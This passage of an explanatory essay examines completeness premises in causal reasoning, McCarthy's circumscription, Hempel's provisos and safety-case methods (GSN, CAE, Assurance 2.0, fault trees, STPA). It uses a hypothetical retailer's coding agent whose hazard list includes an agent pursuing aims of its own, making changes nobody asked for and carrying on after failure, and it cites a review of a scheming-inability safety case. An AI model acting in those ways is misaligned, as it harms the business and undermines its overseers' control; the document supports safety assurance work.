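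We can judge relevance and acceptability from the stated premises. Sufficiency is harder to judge because it also depends on facts the arguer left out. The engineer's April report is relevant and acceptable, but its sufficiency depends on whether anything has hit the bridge since. The test requires enough support but doesn't specify what else to look for.

In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Johnson added a duty that partly makes up for this. He argued that giving reasons is only half of an argument, and that the arguer must also answer known objections and deal with alternative positions. This brings in other people's knowledge of what could be wrong. The philosopher Trudy Govier pointed out that this duty threatens another regress, because each answer to an objection is a further argument with objections of its own. An arguer can stop at the objections that people in the field already take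 seriously, but then the duty is weakest for new ideas, where it matters most, because few people have examined them and they often have few known objections.

### What naming a cause leaves out

After a failure, people often argue from its cause. For example, they might say that a short circuit caused a house fire, so the house will be safe once an electrician has fixed the wiring. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965), the source of the INUS analysis, uses a house fire to show how much such a causal statement omits.

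The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and would not have started if there had been a sprinkler in the right place. Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the sprinkler, and let the other letters stand for the parts of other combinations. Mackie's analysis then says that there is a fire if and only if

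(A and B and not C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

The conditions in each bracket are together sufficient for a fire, and none of them is redundant. The short circuit was the cause because it belonged to the only bracket whose conditions were all met that day. Repairing the wiring rules out the first bracket, but the oil stove could still start a fire.

Mackie points out that we can know that A caused the fire without knowing what else was in its bracket or what the other brackets contain, just as we can know that someone is at the door without knowing who. This is a strength of his account as a description of how people explain events. Preventing them requires much more knowledge, because we have to deal with brackets that have never yet been complete.

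What counts as the cause also depends on which cases we compare. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other exposed men did not. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the causal field, and considers it largely arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause. If investigators treat the lack of a sprinkler as part of what the house is like, they will never name it as a cause. Two teams of investigators can therefore name different causes of the same failure without either being wrong.

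Removing a cause might not have prevented the event. In one of Mackie's examples, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their boss would have sent other people if they hadn't. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007), Mackie's 1974 version of the theory calls a cause a "non-redundant" part of a sufficient condition, while the 1965 version calls it a "necessary" part. The newer word is more accurate because another factor can sometimes take a cause's place.

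### The qualification problem

Unlike Mackie, computer scientists who wanted machines to plan their own actions could not leave gaps in their causal statements, because a machine that reasons by strict logic needs a complete rule before it can conclude that an action will work. In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated the difficulty with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

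In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy also imagined giving someone the old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The person suggests walking to a bridge. When you object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, he replies that it doesn't exclude one either. You rule out bridges, and he proposes a helicopter. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

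The solver makes no logical mistake, because nothing in the puzzle entails that there is no bridge or that the boat is sound. Everyone else assumes both without noticing, and McCarthy wanted a formal rule that would let a machine make the same assumptions.

### Circumscription, step by step

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) expresses exceptions with the symbol *ab*, for "abnormal". McCarthy's rule, circumscription, assumes that the exceptions we can derive from the known facts are the only ones.

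1. Write the rule with an escape clause: if something is a boat and is not abnormal, it can cross the river.
2. Write down the known kinds of abnormality. In this example there is only one: if a boat leaks, it is abnormal.
3. List every situation that is consistent with these two statements.

| Situation | Does the boat leak? | Is it abnormal? | Can it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
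| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

4. Discard every situation that has more abnormality than some other situation on the list. Only situation 1 is left.
5. Accept whatever is true in all the remaining situations. The boat can cross.

Ordinary logic stops at step 3. The boat cannot cross in situations 3 and 5, so it does not follow that it can.

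Suppose we learn that the boat leaks. This rules out situations 1, 2 and 3. The boat is abnormal in both situations 4 and 5, so step 4 discards neither. It can cross in situation 4 but not in situation 5, so we can no longer conclude that it can cross, and we can't conclude that it can't. In Pollock's terms, the leak is an undercutting defeater. This can't happen in ordinary deduction, where adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid.

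In step 4, we have to decide which features may differ between the situations we compare. In the table, both leaking and crossing may vary. TU Dresden's *Circumscription* (2017), a set of lecture slides, uses an example about a bird to show what goes wrong if the result has to stay fixed. If crossing had to stay fixed in the boat example, we could compare situation 3 only with situation 5, where the boat also fails to cross. Both are abnormal, so we could not rule out situation 3, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

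McCarthy's 1984 version lets the result vary, but letting too much vary also causes trouble. His example treats birds as abnormal objects because most objects cannot fly. If the existence of birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries may also vary, abnormality is lowest when there are no birds at all.

Circumscription shows which conclusions depend on the list of exceptions being complete, but it can't add to the list. If nobody had written down that leaks matter, the machine would still conclude that the boat could cross after learning about the leak. McCarthy wrote that the conclusion is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account, and he called circumscription "a rule of conjecture" when we use it outside puzzles.

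In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock described AI researchers' theories of defeasible reasoning as "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve", because they left out kinds of reasoning that people use. This criticism is fair to some of them. Although circumscription can represent undercutting defeaters, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that default logic, a popular rival, cannot do so in its original form.

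### Hempel's provisos

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, argued that even predictions in physics, where the laws are precise, depend on the same kind of assumption. Break a bar magnet in two, hang the halves near each other on long threads, and the theory of magnetism predicts that they will swing into a straight line. They won't if there is another strong magnet nearby or a draft in the room, and the theory doesn't rule out either one. Lange (1993) gives a simpler example. A heated metal bar is supposed to lengthen in proportion to the rise in temperature, but it won't if someone is hammering on one end.

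Hempel called these essential but usually unstated assumptions provisos, and described them as "assumptions of completeness". For two stars that orbit each other, he wrote the prediction as

(P and S₁ and T) → S₂

where S₁ gives the masses, positions and velocities of the stars now, T is Newton's theory, S₂ gives their state at a later time, and P is the proviso that nothing else affects their motion. With P included, the prediction follows by logic. As with Harry, all the doubt has moved into the added premise.

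P is also hard to state. The theory of gravitation describes one force and doesn't specify which others exist, so we can't use it to list the forces that must be absent. Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, so we can instead say that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. But to apply this to real stars, we have to assume that we have counted everything that contributes to the total.

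Hempel's proviso is stronger than McCarthy's conjecture. In circumscription, we assume that the only exceptions are those that follow from what we know, which is a reasonable way to decide what to believe for now. For the proviso to be true, S₁ must include every factor that affects the stars, known or unknown, so someone who has used all the available information can still be wrong about P.

Hempel and McCarthy both considered replacing the assumption with probabilities, and both doubted that it would work. Hempel observed that the theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often drafts or stray magnets interfere. McCarthy objected that people solving the puzzle don't have in mind a list of possibilities, such as bridges and sea monsters, to which they could assign probabilities.

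In Hempel's examples, scientists usually discover that a proviso is false because a prediction fails. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. But a failed prediction does not always lead scientists to the missing factor. When Felix Ehrenhaft measured electric charges smaller than Robert Millikan's theory allowed, Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a weakening battery might be responsible. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got the odd results. Nobody ever fully explained them, but other scientists generally could not reproduce them, and Millikan's theory succeeded elsewhere.

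Hempel thought that scientists normally search only for the kinds of disturbance that accepted theories recognize. This keeps the search manageable, but it means that a new kind of factor is likely to be found only by accident. Henri Becquerel, for example, discovered radioactivity in 1896 after uranium salts darkened a photographic plate in a closed drawer. Physicists can safely learn this way because a darkened plate or a wrongly predicted orbit harms nobody. But if engineers wrongly predict that a bridge will hold because they missed a factor, they learn of it when the bridge collapses.

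### When it is reasonable to conclude that there is nothing else

If something isn't on our list, we can sometimes rightly infer that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flight database. If the database lists no flight at a certain time, we can infer that there is none. The inference is good because the people who maintain the database are supposed to enter every flight. In an example from the computer scientist Robert C. Moore, I can conclude that I have no sister because I don't know of one, and I would almost certainly know if I had one.

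Even with a good list, treating everything we can't prove as false can lead to a contradiction. Suppose we know that at least one of two valves leaks, but not which. Since we can't prove that either one leaks, we would conclude that neither does, which contradicts what we know. TU Dresden's slides use an example of the same form to show that circumscription avoids the contradiction. With circumscription, we would conclude that exactly one valve leaks, but this is still a guess, since both might be leaking.

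Moore's example suggests that a premise of the form "there is nothing else" needs support from a reason to believe that we would know if there were something else. People have such a reason when the premise is about their own sisters, and travelers have one when it is about scheduled flights. In the early nineteenth century, nobody knew of a planet beyond Uranus, but this was weak evidence that there was none, because astronomers had little reason to think they would already have recognized one. For the inspected bridge, the reason would have to come from how people monitor it rather than from better measurements in April. For example, there might be a rule that someone reports every collision and an engineer then checks the piers.

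## How safety engineers write an argument down and check that it is complete

Safety engineers write their arguments in notations that let a reviewer challenge each step and see where the argument depends on a complete list. They also use hazard analysis to search for ways a system could cause harm, which is supposed to give reason to think the list is complete.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on Toulmin's layout. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines six main elements. The examples below come from a GSN version of the retailer's argument about its coding agent.

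| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | Makes a claim | G1: The agent will not cause a costly outage |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Describes how subgoals support a goal | S1: Argue over all identified hazards |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to a piece of evidence | Sn1: Results of the alignment tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Sets the scope or defines terms | C1: The online shop, this version of the agent, the next twelve months |
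| Assumption | Oval marked A | States something without support | A1: The company has identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Explains why a claim or strategy is acceptable | J1: Company policy is to argue hazard by hazard |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed.

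Strategy S1 leads to five subgoals, one for each hazard on the company's list.

| Hazard on the list | Subgoal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent helps someone mount an attack | G2: It lacks the skill | Capability tests |
| The agent pursues aims of its own | G3: It pursues the company's aims | Alignment tests |
| The agent interferes with outside systems | G4: It cannot reach the internet | Network settings |
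| The agent makes changes nobody asked for | G5: A reviewer would stop them | Review records |
| The agent carries on after something goes wrong | G6: The company can switch it off | A shutdown drill |

By placing G2 to G6 under G1, the author asserts that they are sufficient for it. The strategy box only describes this step, and the author would be asserting the same thing without it. A requested change based on outdated information caused the outage. None of the five subgoals covers such a change, so all five can be true while G1 is false.

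Eliminating all identified hazards is sufficient for safety only if no hazards have been missed. The standard gives an example strategy of eliminating all hazards and attaches the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". This assumption is the completeness premise, and the standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author who follows the example therefore puts the most doubtful claim in the one element that needs no evidence. The author could instead write the claim as a goal and support it, but the notation doesn't require this.

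The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram is meant to help readers understand and dispute the argument. A reviewer can draw a dashed arrow from a counterargument to any element or other arrow, and put a cross through whatever the counterargument defeats. The group warns reviewers not to attack evidence when the fault lies in how the author uses it. For example, the retailer's review records may be accurate, but the inference from "a person signed off every change" to "a person would stop a bad one" is weak.

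### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), an explicit argument has to join each claim to the subclaims or evidence below it. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. There are five:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The agent is safe" becomes "the agent will not stop sales for more than ten minutes in the next year".
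- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each hazard.
- Substitution passes from a claim about one thing to a claim about another. For example, a change that works on a copy of the shop should also work on the real one.
- Calculation derives one figure from others, such as the yearly number of outages from the number of changes and the failure rate per change.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence, such as the review records.

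A step can also have a side-claim, which states what else must be true for the step to work. In CAE, the main step of the retailer's argument looks like this:

- **Claim:** The agent will not cause a costly outage.
- **Argument:** Decomposition by hazard.
- **Subclaims:** The company has controlled each of the five listed hazards (G2 to G6 above).
- **Side-claim:** No other hazard could lead to a costly outage, and controlling each hazard separately is enough to control them all together.
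- **Evidence:** The same tests, settings, records and drill as before, each attached to its subclaim.

The side-claim has two parts because a list can be complete and still be insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask for evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements", meaning that if it holds for each part, it holds for the whole. Safeguards that interact can break the second condition. Suppose the retailer's block on internet access also prevents the agent from seeing traffic on the live shop. The block then makes a different hazard more likely, because the agent can't check whether the checkout uses a table and relies more heavily on the wiki.

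CAE provides a place for the side-claim, but authors often leave it empty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits side-claims "for conciseness" and notes that a real application would need them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers also reported missing side-warrants, among other defects. The CASCADE method, described in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), is stricter because it requires every strategy to have at least one completeness claim, meaning a claim that the strategy covers "all and only the relevant claims". This prevents authors from omitting the claim, but they still have to find evidence for it.

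### Fault trees, cut sets and path sets

A fault tree starts from a failure and works down to the events that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the shop's checkout runs on two database servers, A and B, either of which can do the whole job. Both depend on a network switch, C. The tree is then

checkout fails = C fails or (A fails and B fails)

A cut set is a set of events that are jointly sufficient for the failure. It is minimal if removing any one event makes it insufficient. Each minimal cut set corresponds to one of Mackie's brackets. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}. The set {A, C} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the failure of C is enough by itself.

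A path set is a set of components that are jointly sufficient for success if they all work. To find the path sets, we negate the tree:

checkout works = C works and (A works or B works)
= (A works and C works) or (B works and C works)

The minimal path sets are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}. Each shares at least one component with every cut set. For example, {A, C} blocks the cut set {C} because it contains C, and blocks {A, B} because it contains A. {A, B} is not a path set, because it shares no component with {C}. The same rule applied to safeguards in the retailer's outage, where a sufficient list had to remove a necessary part of every harm pathway.

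Now suppose the engineers have overlooked event D, in which somebody deletes a table that the checkout uses and the servers copy the deletion to each other. Then {D} is a new minimal cut set. The old cut sets are still correct, since the checkout still fails if C fails. But {A, C} is no longer a path set, because A and C can both work while the table is missing. An incomplete fault tree can therefore be right about every way of failing that it contains and still be wrong about what is enough for success, which is the conclusion that safety arguments need.

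The tree also assumes that a working component never makes things worse. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, discuss a system with two redundant parts, A and B, where either is enough for safety. They reject the single claim "A works or B works" because the argument's author could examine only the case where A works. They want three subclaims, covering A working alone, B working alone and both working together, since two working parts "might get in each other's way". The retailer's servers could do so if they lost contact and both kept accepting orders, each selling the last item in stock.

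### Hazard and operability studies

Fault trees are useful for analyzing a failure that someone has already thought of, while hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) are meant to help people think of more. Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team goes through the design part by part, states what each part is supposed to do, and applies a fixed list of guide words to that description to find possible deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

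Here is part of such a study for the intention "the agent deletes tables that nothing uses".

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes nothing, and the database fills up |
| More | It deletes more tables than the request covered |
| Part of | It deletes a table but leaves code that refers to it |
| Other than | It deletes a table that something still uses |
| Early | It deletes a table before the last program has stopped using it |

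The words "other than" prompt the team to consider the deviation that leads to the outage. The team must still recognize that this deviation is possible, which is easier if someone from the checkout team is present and knows that the wiki is unreliable. The guide words make the search systematic only for the parts the team has listed. If everyone sees the wiki as documentation rather than part of the system, nobody will ask what happens when it is wrong.

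### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no component breaks. She treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give instructions based on their picture of the situation, and harm can follow when that picture is wrong. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the retailer, the loss is a long halt in sales, and the hazard is a live shop that lacks data it needs.
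2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back to them. The agent proposes changes, the reviewer approves them and the release process installs them. The agent and the reviewer both learn about the database from the wiki.
3. Find the instructions that could be unsafe. For each one, ask about giving it, not giving it, giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Approving a deletion is unsafe if the checkout still uses the table.
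4. Work out why somebody might give the unsafe instruction. The reviewer might approve the deletion because the wiki calls the table unused, and nobody has to update the wiki when the code changes.

STPA suits the retailer's problem better than a fault tree of broken parts, because in the story every part worked as designed. But the answer is easy to find when we already know what went wrong. An analyst who left the wiki out of the diagram in step 2 would miss the same pathway as before, and one who listed only data theft as a loss in step 1 would have no reason to look for an outage.

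HAZOP and STPA both replace the overly broad question "what could go wrong?" with a long series of narrower ones. This gives some reason to think that the team would have noticed any other hazard. That reason is weaker if the description of the system leaves out something that matters, so the premise that the list of hazards is complete depends partly on the description being complete.

### Assurance deficits

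Engineers use hazard analysis to look for weaknesses in the system. They also need to look for weaknesses in the argument, such as a test that doesn't measure what its author thinks it measures.

In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and others proposed writing two linked arguments. The safety argument covers how the company has dealt with the hazards, and a separate confidence argument gives the reasons to trust each step of it. The confidence argument includes a list of assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, and the reasons the remaining ones are tolerable. In the current version of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a small black square on an arrow marks a step that has its own confidence argument.

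The retailer could put a square on the link between strategy S1 and the hazard list. The confidence argument would then record who drew up the list, what method they used and what they didn't know. The two obvious deficits would be that nobody from the checkout team took part and that nobody had checked the wiki against the code. Assumption A1 would become a claim with reasons for and against it. Keeping the confidence argument separate also keeps the main diagram short, but a busy reader might look only at that diagram.

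### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that we could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this idea to safety cases in *Eliminative Induction*. On their account, confidence in a claim grows as we eliminate reasons to doubt it. The method became known as eliminative argumentation.

To Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters, eliminative argumentation adds undermining defeaters, which attack evidence, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. The retailer's argument is open to all three:

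- Rebutting: *The agent deleted a live table during a trial.*
- Undermining: *Reviewers sometimes sign off in batches at the end of the day.*
- Undercutting: *A reviewer who reads the same wiki page as the agent will miss the agent's mistake.*

The author keeps adding defeaters, and evidence against them, until each line of the argument ends in a doubt that is either eliminated or still open. The third doubt was the one that mattered, and the retailer's original argument had no natural place for it.

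According to Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". The completeness premise is back, this time as a claim about doubts. Suppose U means that the system is unsafe, and D₁ to Dₙ are reasons that would each make it so:

(D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ) → U

Refuting every D does not prove that U is false. Logicians call that mistake denying the antecedent. We would also need the converse:

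U → (D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ)

In other words, if the system is unsafe, it must be for one of the listed reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an author can make the same mistake when turning a positive argument into a negative one. They note that the step is valid when "if" can be replaced with "if and only if".

A long list of refuted doubts can also mislead if authors fill it with doubts they know how to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) discusses such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends that authors record why they included each doubt, how serious it is, and what they assumed in judging it. This record matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use it to check the dismissal.

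### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, builds on CAE. Engineers write a positive argument for safety, then challenge it with defeaters and record the results. The argument must justify "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The method allows small residual doubts if the engineers knowingly accept them.

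Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby illustrate the procedure with an electric light. An electrician has installed it, and we want to know that it is OK.

1. The argument has three subclaims: the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A side-claim states that nothing else needs checking.
2. A critic attaches a defeater to the side-claim, because a light that works today might soon fail. The side-claim now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top.
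3. The authors investigate. The bulb might wear out, but it turns out to be an LED with a long life, which refutes that possibility. Nobody has yet examined whether the switch or the wiring will last.
4. The defeater is neither confirmed nor refuted, so the top claim is still unsupported. The authors realize that "OK" should have meant "works now and will keep working for a stated time", and they rewrite the argument to cover both.

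The argument in this example missed a condition because a word in its top claim was ambiguous. Inspecting the bulb, switch and wiring more closely would not have revealed the problem. The retailer's phrase "a person reviews its actions" is also ambiguous, so it could hide a missing condition too.

If the authors confirm a defeater, they must change the system or the argument, or accept the problem as a residual risk. If they refute it, the software keeps it as a comment for future reviewers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to the most capable AI systems: a safety case is incomplete, and its top claim has no support, until its authors have refuted or accepted every potential defeater.

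Assurance 2.0 also has a test for whether evidence deserves a place in the argument. Evidence e should favor a claim c over its negation. One measure of this is

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

which ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for weak evidence. Let e be "the reviewer approved the command" and c be "the command is harmless". In the test that Hyrax described, the human testers let through 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. Even if they had approved every harmless command, the measure would be (1 − 0.864)/(1 + 0.864), or about 0.07. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a command is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgments such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but the question is the same. They also show how it can expose a badly worded claim. "The system passed N tests" could be true of almost any system if failures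 along the way don't count, so the claim should be that it passed N tests in a row without any failures.

Deciding which remaining doubts are "credible" is harder. By Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, confidence is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts we don't know about. For an open-ended system there may always be some, so in practice the standard depends on how hard people have looked. The tool doesn't measure this. By default, as in Dung's scheme, it accepts whatever nobody has attacked, though refuted defeaters kept as comments show where people have looked. Bloomfield and colleagues say their procedure covers how to represent, assess and record defeaters, and they leave the systematic search for them to separate work.

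### Whether each step must be deductive

A deductive step guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while an inductive step only makes the conclusion likely. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes arguments in safety and similar cases as typically inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby think such arguments should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

The best argument against inductive steps is that they conceal what is missing. If a retailer says that five conditions "strongly support" the claim that there will be no outage, a critic can reply only that the support seems too weak. If the retailer has to say what would turn the five conditions into a guarantee, it must write down that there are no other hazards and that the safeguards don't interfere with each other. The critic can then attack either statement. Authors who can't fill a gap yet may add a side-claim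 that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence, as a reminder. The conclusion is still uncertain, because the premises are at best plausible.

The best argument for inductive steps is that no realistic list of facts about a shop, its software and its staff guarantees anything about next year. As in the argument about Harry, adding a premise that makes the step valid only moves the doubt to that premise. It also makes the diagram look like a proof, so readers may trust it more than they should. An engineer who writes "these measures make an outage unlikely, and the following things could upset that judgment" claims less and may describe the evidence more accurately. Deductive arguments also take longer to write and read, which is presumably why even specialists drop the side-claims when they want to be concise.

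Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, has described several schools of thought about what safety arguments are for and what form they should take. The differences over purpose explain some of the disagreement about form. A company explaining its judgment to a regulator needs a readable account, while a reviewer looking for gaps needs to see every premise.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Bloomfield and Rushby let people accept evidence once it is weighty enough, so even their arguments rest on judgments of likelihood. For the steps above the evidence, the deductive rule is useful when the added premise is specific, such as "These are the only five hazards", because engineers can then investigate it. A premise such as "If the five subclaims are true, there will be no outage" gives them nothing specific to investigate, so an inductive step with a note that the subclaims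 may not be sufficient would be just as useful.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favor evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In hazard analysis, they instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. On her view, a safety case may therefore persuade readers because it is skillfully written, even if the system is unsafe.

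The usual safeguard is outside review. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that competent reviewers are a good defense, but observe that they typically review the case only occasionally and mostly toward the end, when the company already has a finished product and a release date. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires authors to look for defeaters throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a different team argues that the system is unsafe. The second team has an easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. But if it works entirely independently, it may spend its time on objections unrelated to the original argument.

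Others try to use the bias. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical products, describes in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* how it added eliminative argumentation to GSN. The engineer now had to argue that the system is unsafe and record every doubt about it. If people tend to find what they are looking for, she should now find problems. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and the same engineer must eventually eliminate those doubts before the product can ship.

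Another reply is that Leveson's objection also applies to hazard analysis. A team using STPA has the same employer and deadline as a team writing a safety case, and it too can stop early or leave an awkward part out of the diagram. That seems right about incentives, but it doesn't address her point about the question the team sets out to answer. Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation are in effect concessions to that point, because they make the search for faults part of writing the case.

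These replies explain how engineers ought to work, but they don't show that the resulting systems are safer. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) supports the practice but acknowledges the critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that it is effective. The paper says that organizations adopt it because it seems sensible.

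### What the BIG argument asks of AI systems

Habli and Hawkins work at the University of York, where GSN began. Their objection to recent safety cases for the most capable AI models is that these concentrate on what a model can do, in isolation from any particular use. The BIG argument is a GSN template for the whole system around the model. The letters stand for balanced (it weighs safety against other values), integrated (it connects technical claims with social and ethical ones) and grounded (it uses established safety engineering). It has four linked parts:

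- The ethics argument asks who benefits, who bears the remaining risk, and whether that is fair.
- The system argument covers the equipment, people and procedures around the model, both in the conditions the designers planned for and outside them.
- One model argument covers models that developers train for a single purpose, including their data and test results.
- Another covers general-purpose models, including tests of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

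The retailer's first two conditions would belong in the argument about its general-purpose model. The outage came from the wiki, the review and the release process, which all belong in the system argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue similarly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention has drifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", and that this is the opposite of what safety requires.

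In one of the York group's examples, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The designers identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, and derived four requirements from them. The service must locate a fire to within 200 meters, alert the emergency services within three hours of its start, and recognize 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The service could meet all four requirements and still not save a town, because the fire brigade might have no crew free or might not trust the alert. Whether that matters depends on what the top claim covers, so engineers have to state in the system argument where the satellite's responsibility ends.

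Another example shows why the people who do the work should help to describe it. In intensive care, the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives an intravenous drug. In emergencies, doctors sometimes tell the nurse to give the drug before they have written the prescription. An AI system that always required the prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Engineers who relied only on the written procedure, much as the retailer's agent relied on the wiki, would miss this hazard.

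The BIG argument also addresses the completeness premise. Habli and colleagues call it fundamental to have confidence that the designers have identified all hazardous scenarios. They mark the link to the list of scenarios with one of GSN's black squares, which requires a separate argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated the list. This is better than just assuming the list is complete, although the template can't establish whether a particular list is good enough. Making that argument is easier for a wildfire detector, with one function and a known orbit, than for a general-purpose model whose developer doesn't know where customers will use it. With a general-purpose model, much of the system argument has to be made by the customer, who knows the setting, such as a shop or hospital, but has usually seen only part of the developer's evidence about the model.

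## How much doubt an incomplete list leaves

Even a careful hazard analysis may miss a hazard. Elementary probability shows how much this possibility adds to the total risk, and why better evidence about the listed hazards doesn't reduce that amount.

### An upper limit on the risk

Harm can come about in two ways. Either at least one of the listed conditions fails, or all of them hold and harm happens anyway. The probability that at least one condition fails is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities of failing. For the retailer's five conditions and a costly outage H, this gives

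P(H) ≤ P(not S₁) + P(not S₂) + … + P(not S₅) + P(H and S₁ and S₂ and … and S₅)

The limit holds whether or not the conditions are independent. It usually overstates the risk, because a condition can fail without causing an outage.

Suppose the retailer is 99% sure that each condition will hold for the coming year, and sees a 10% chance of an outage through some unlisted pathway.

| Confidence in each condition | Doubt about the five conditions | Unlisted pathways | Upper limit |
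|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Cutting the doubt about every listed condition to a tenth lowers the upper limit by only 4.5 percentage points. Halving the last term lowers it as much as becoming certain of all five conditions would. The last term is also a lower limit, since an outage through an unlisted pathway is still an outage. While it stays at 10%, testing the five conditions cannot bring the total below 10%.

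The retailer can estimate the first five terms from tests and records, but the 10% is a guess. Companies that leave out the last term in effect set it to zero, and experiments suggest that people tend to underestimate what a list omits.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

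P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

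A missing item is one such flaw. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues also count mistaken theories and calculation errors as flaws. The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted.

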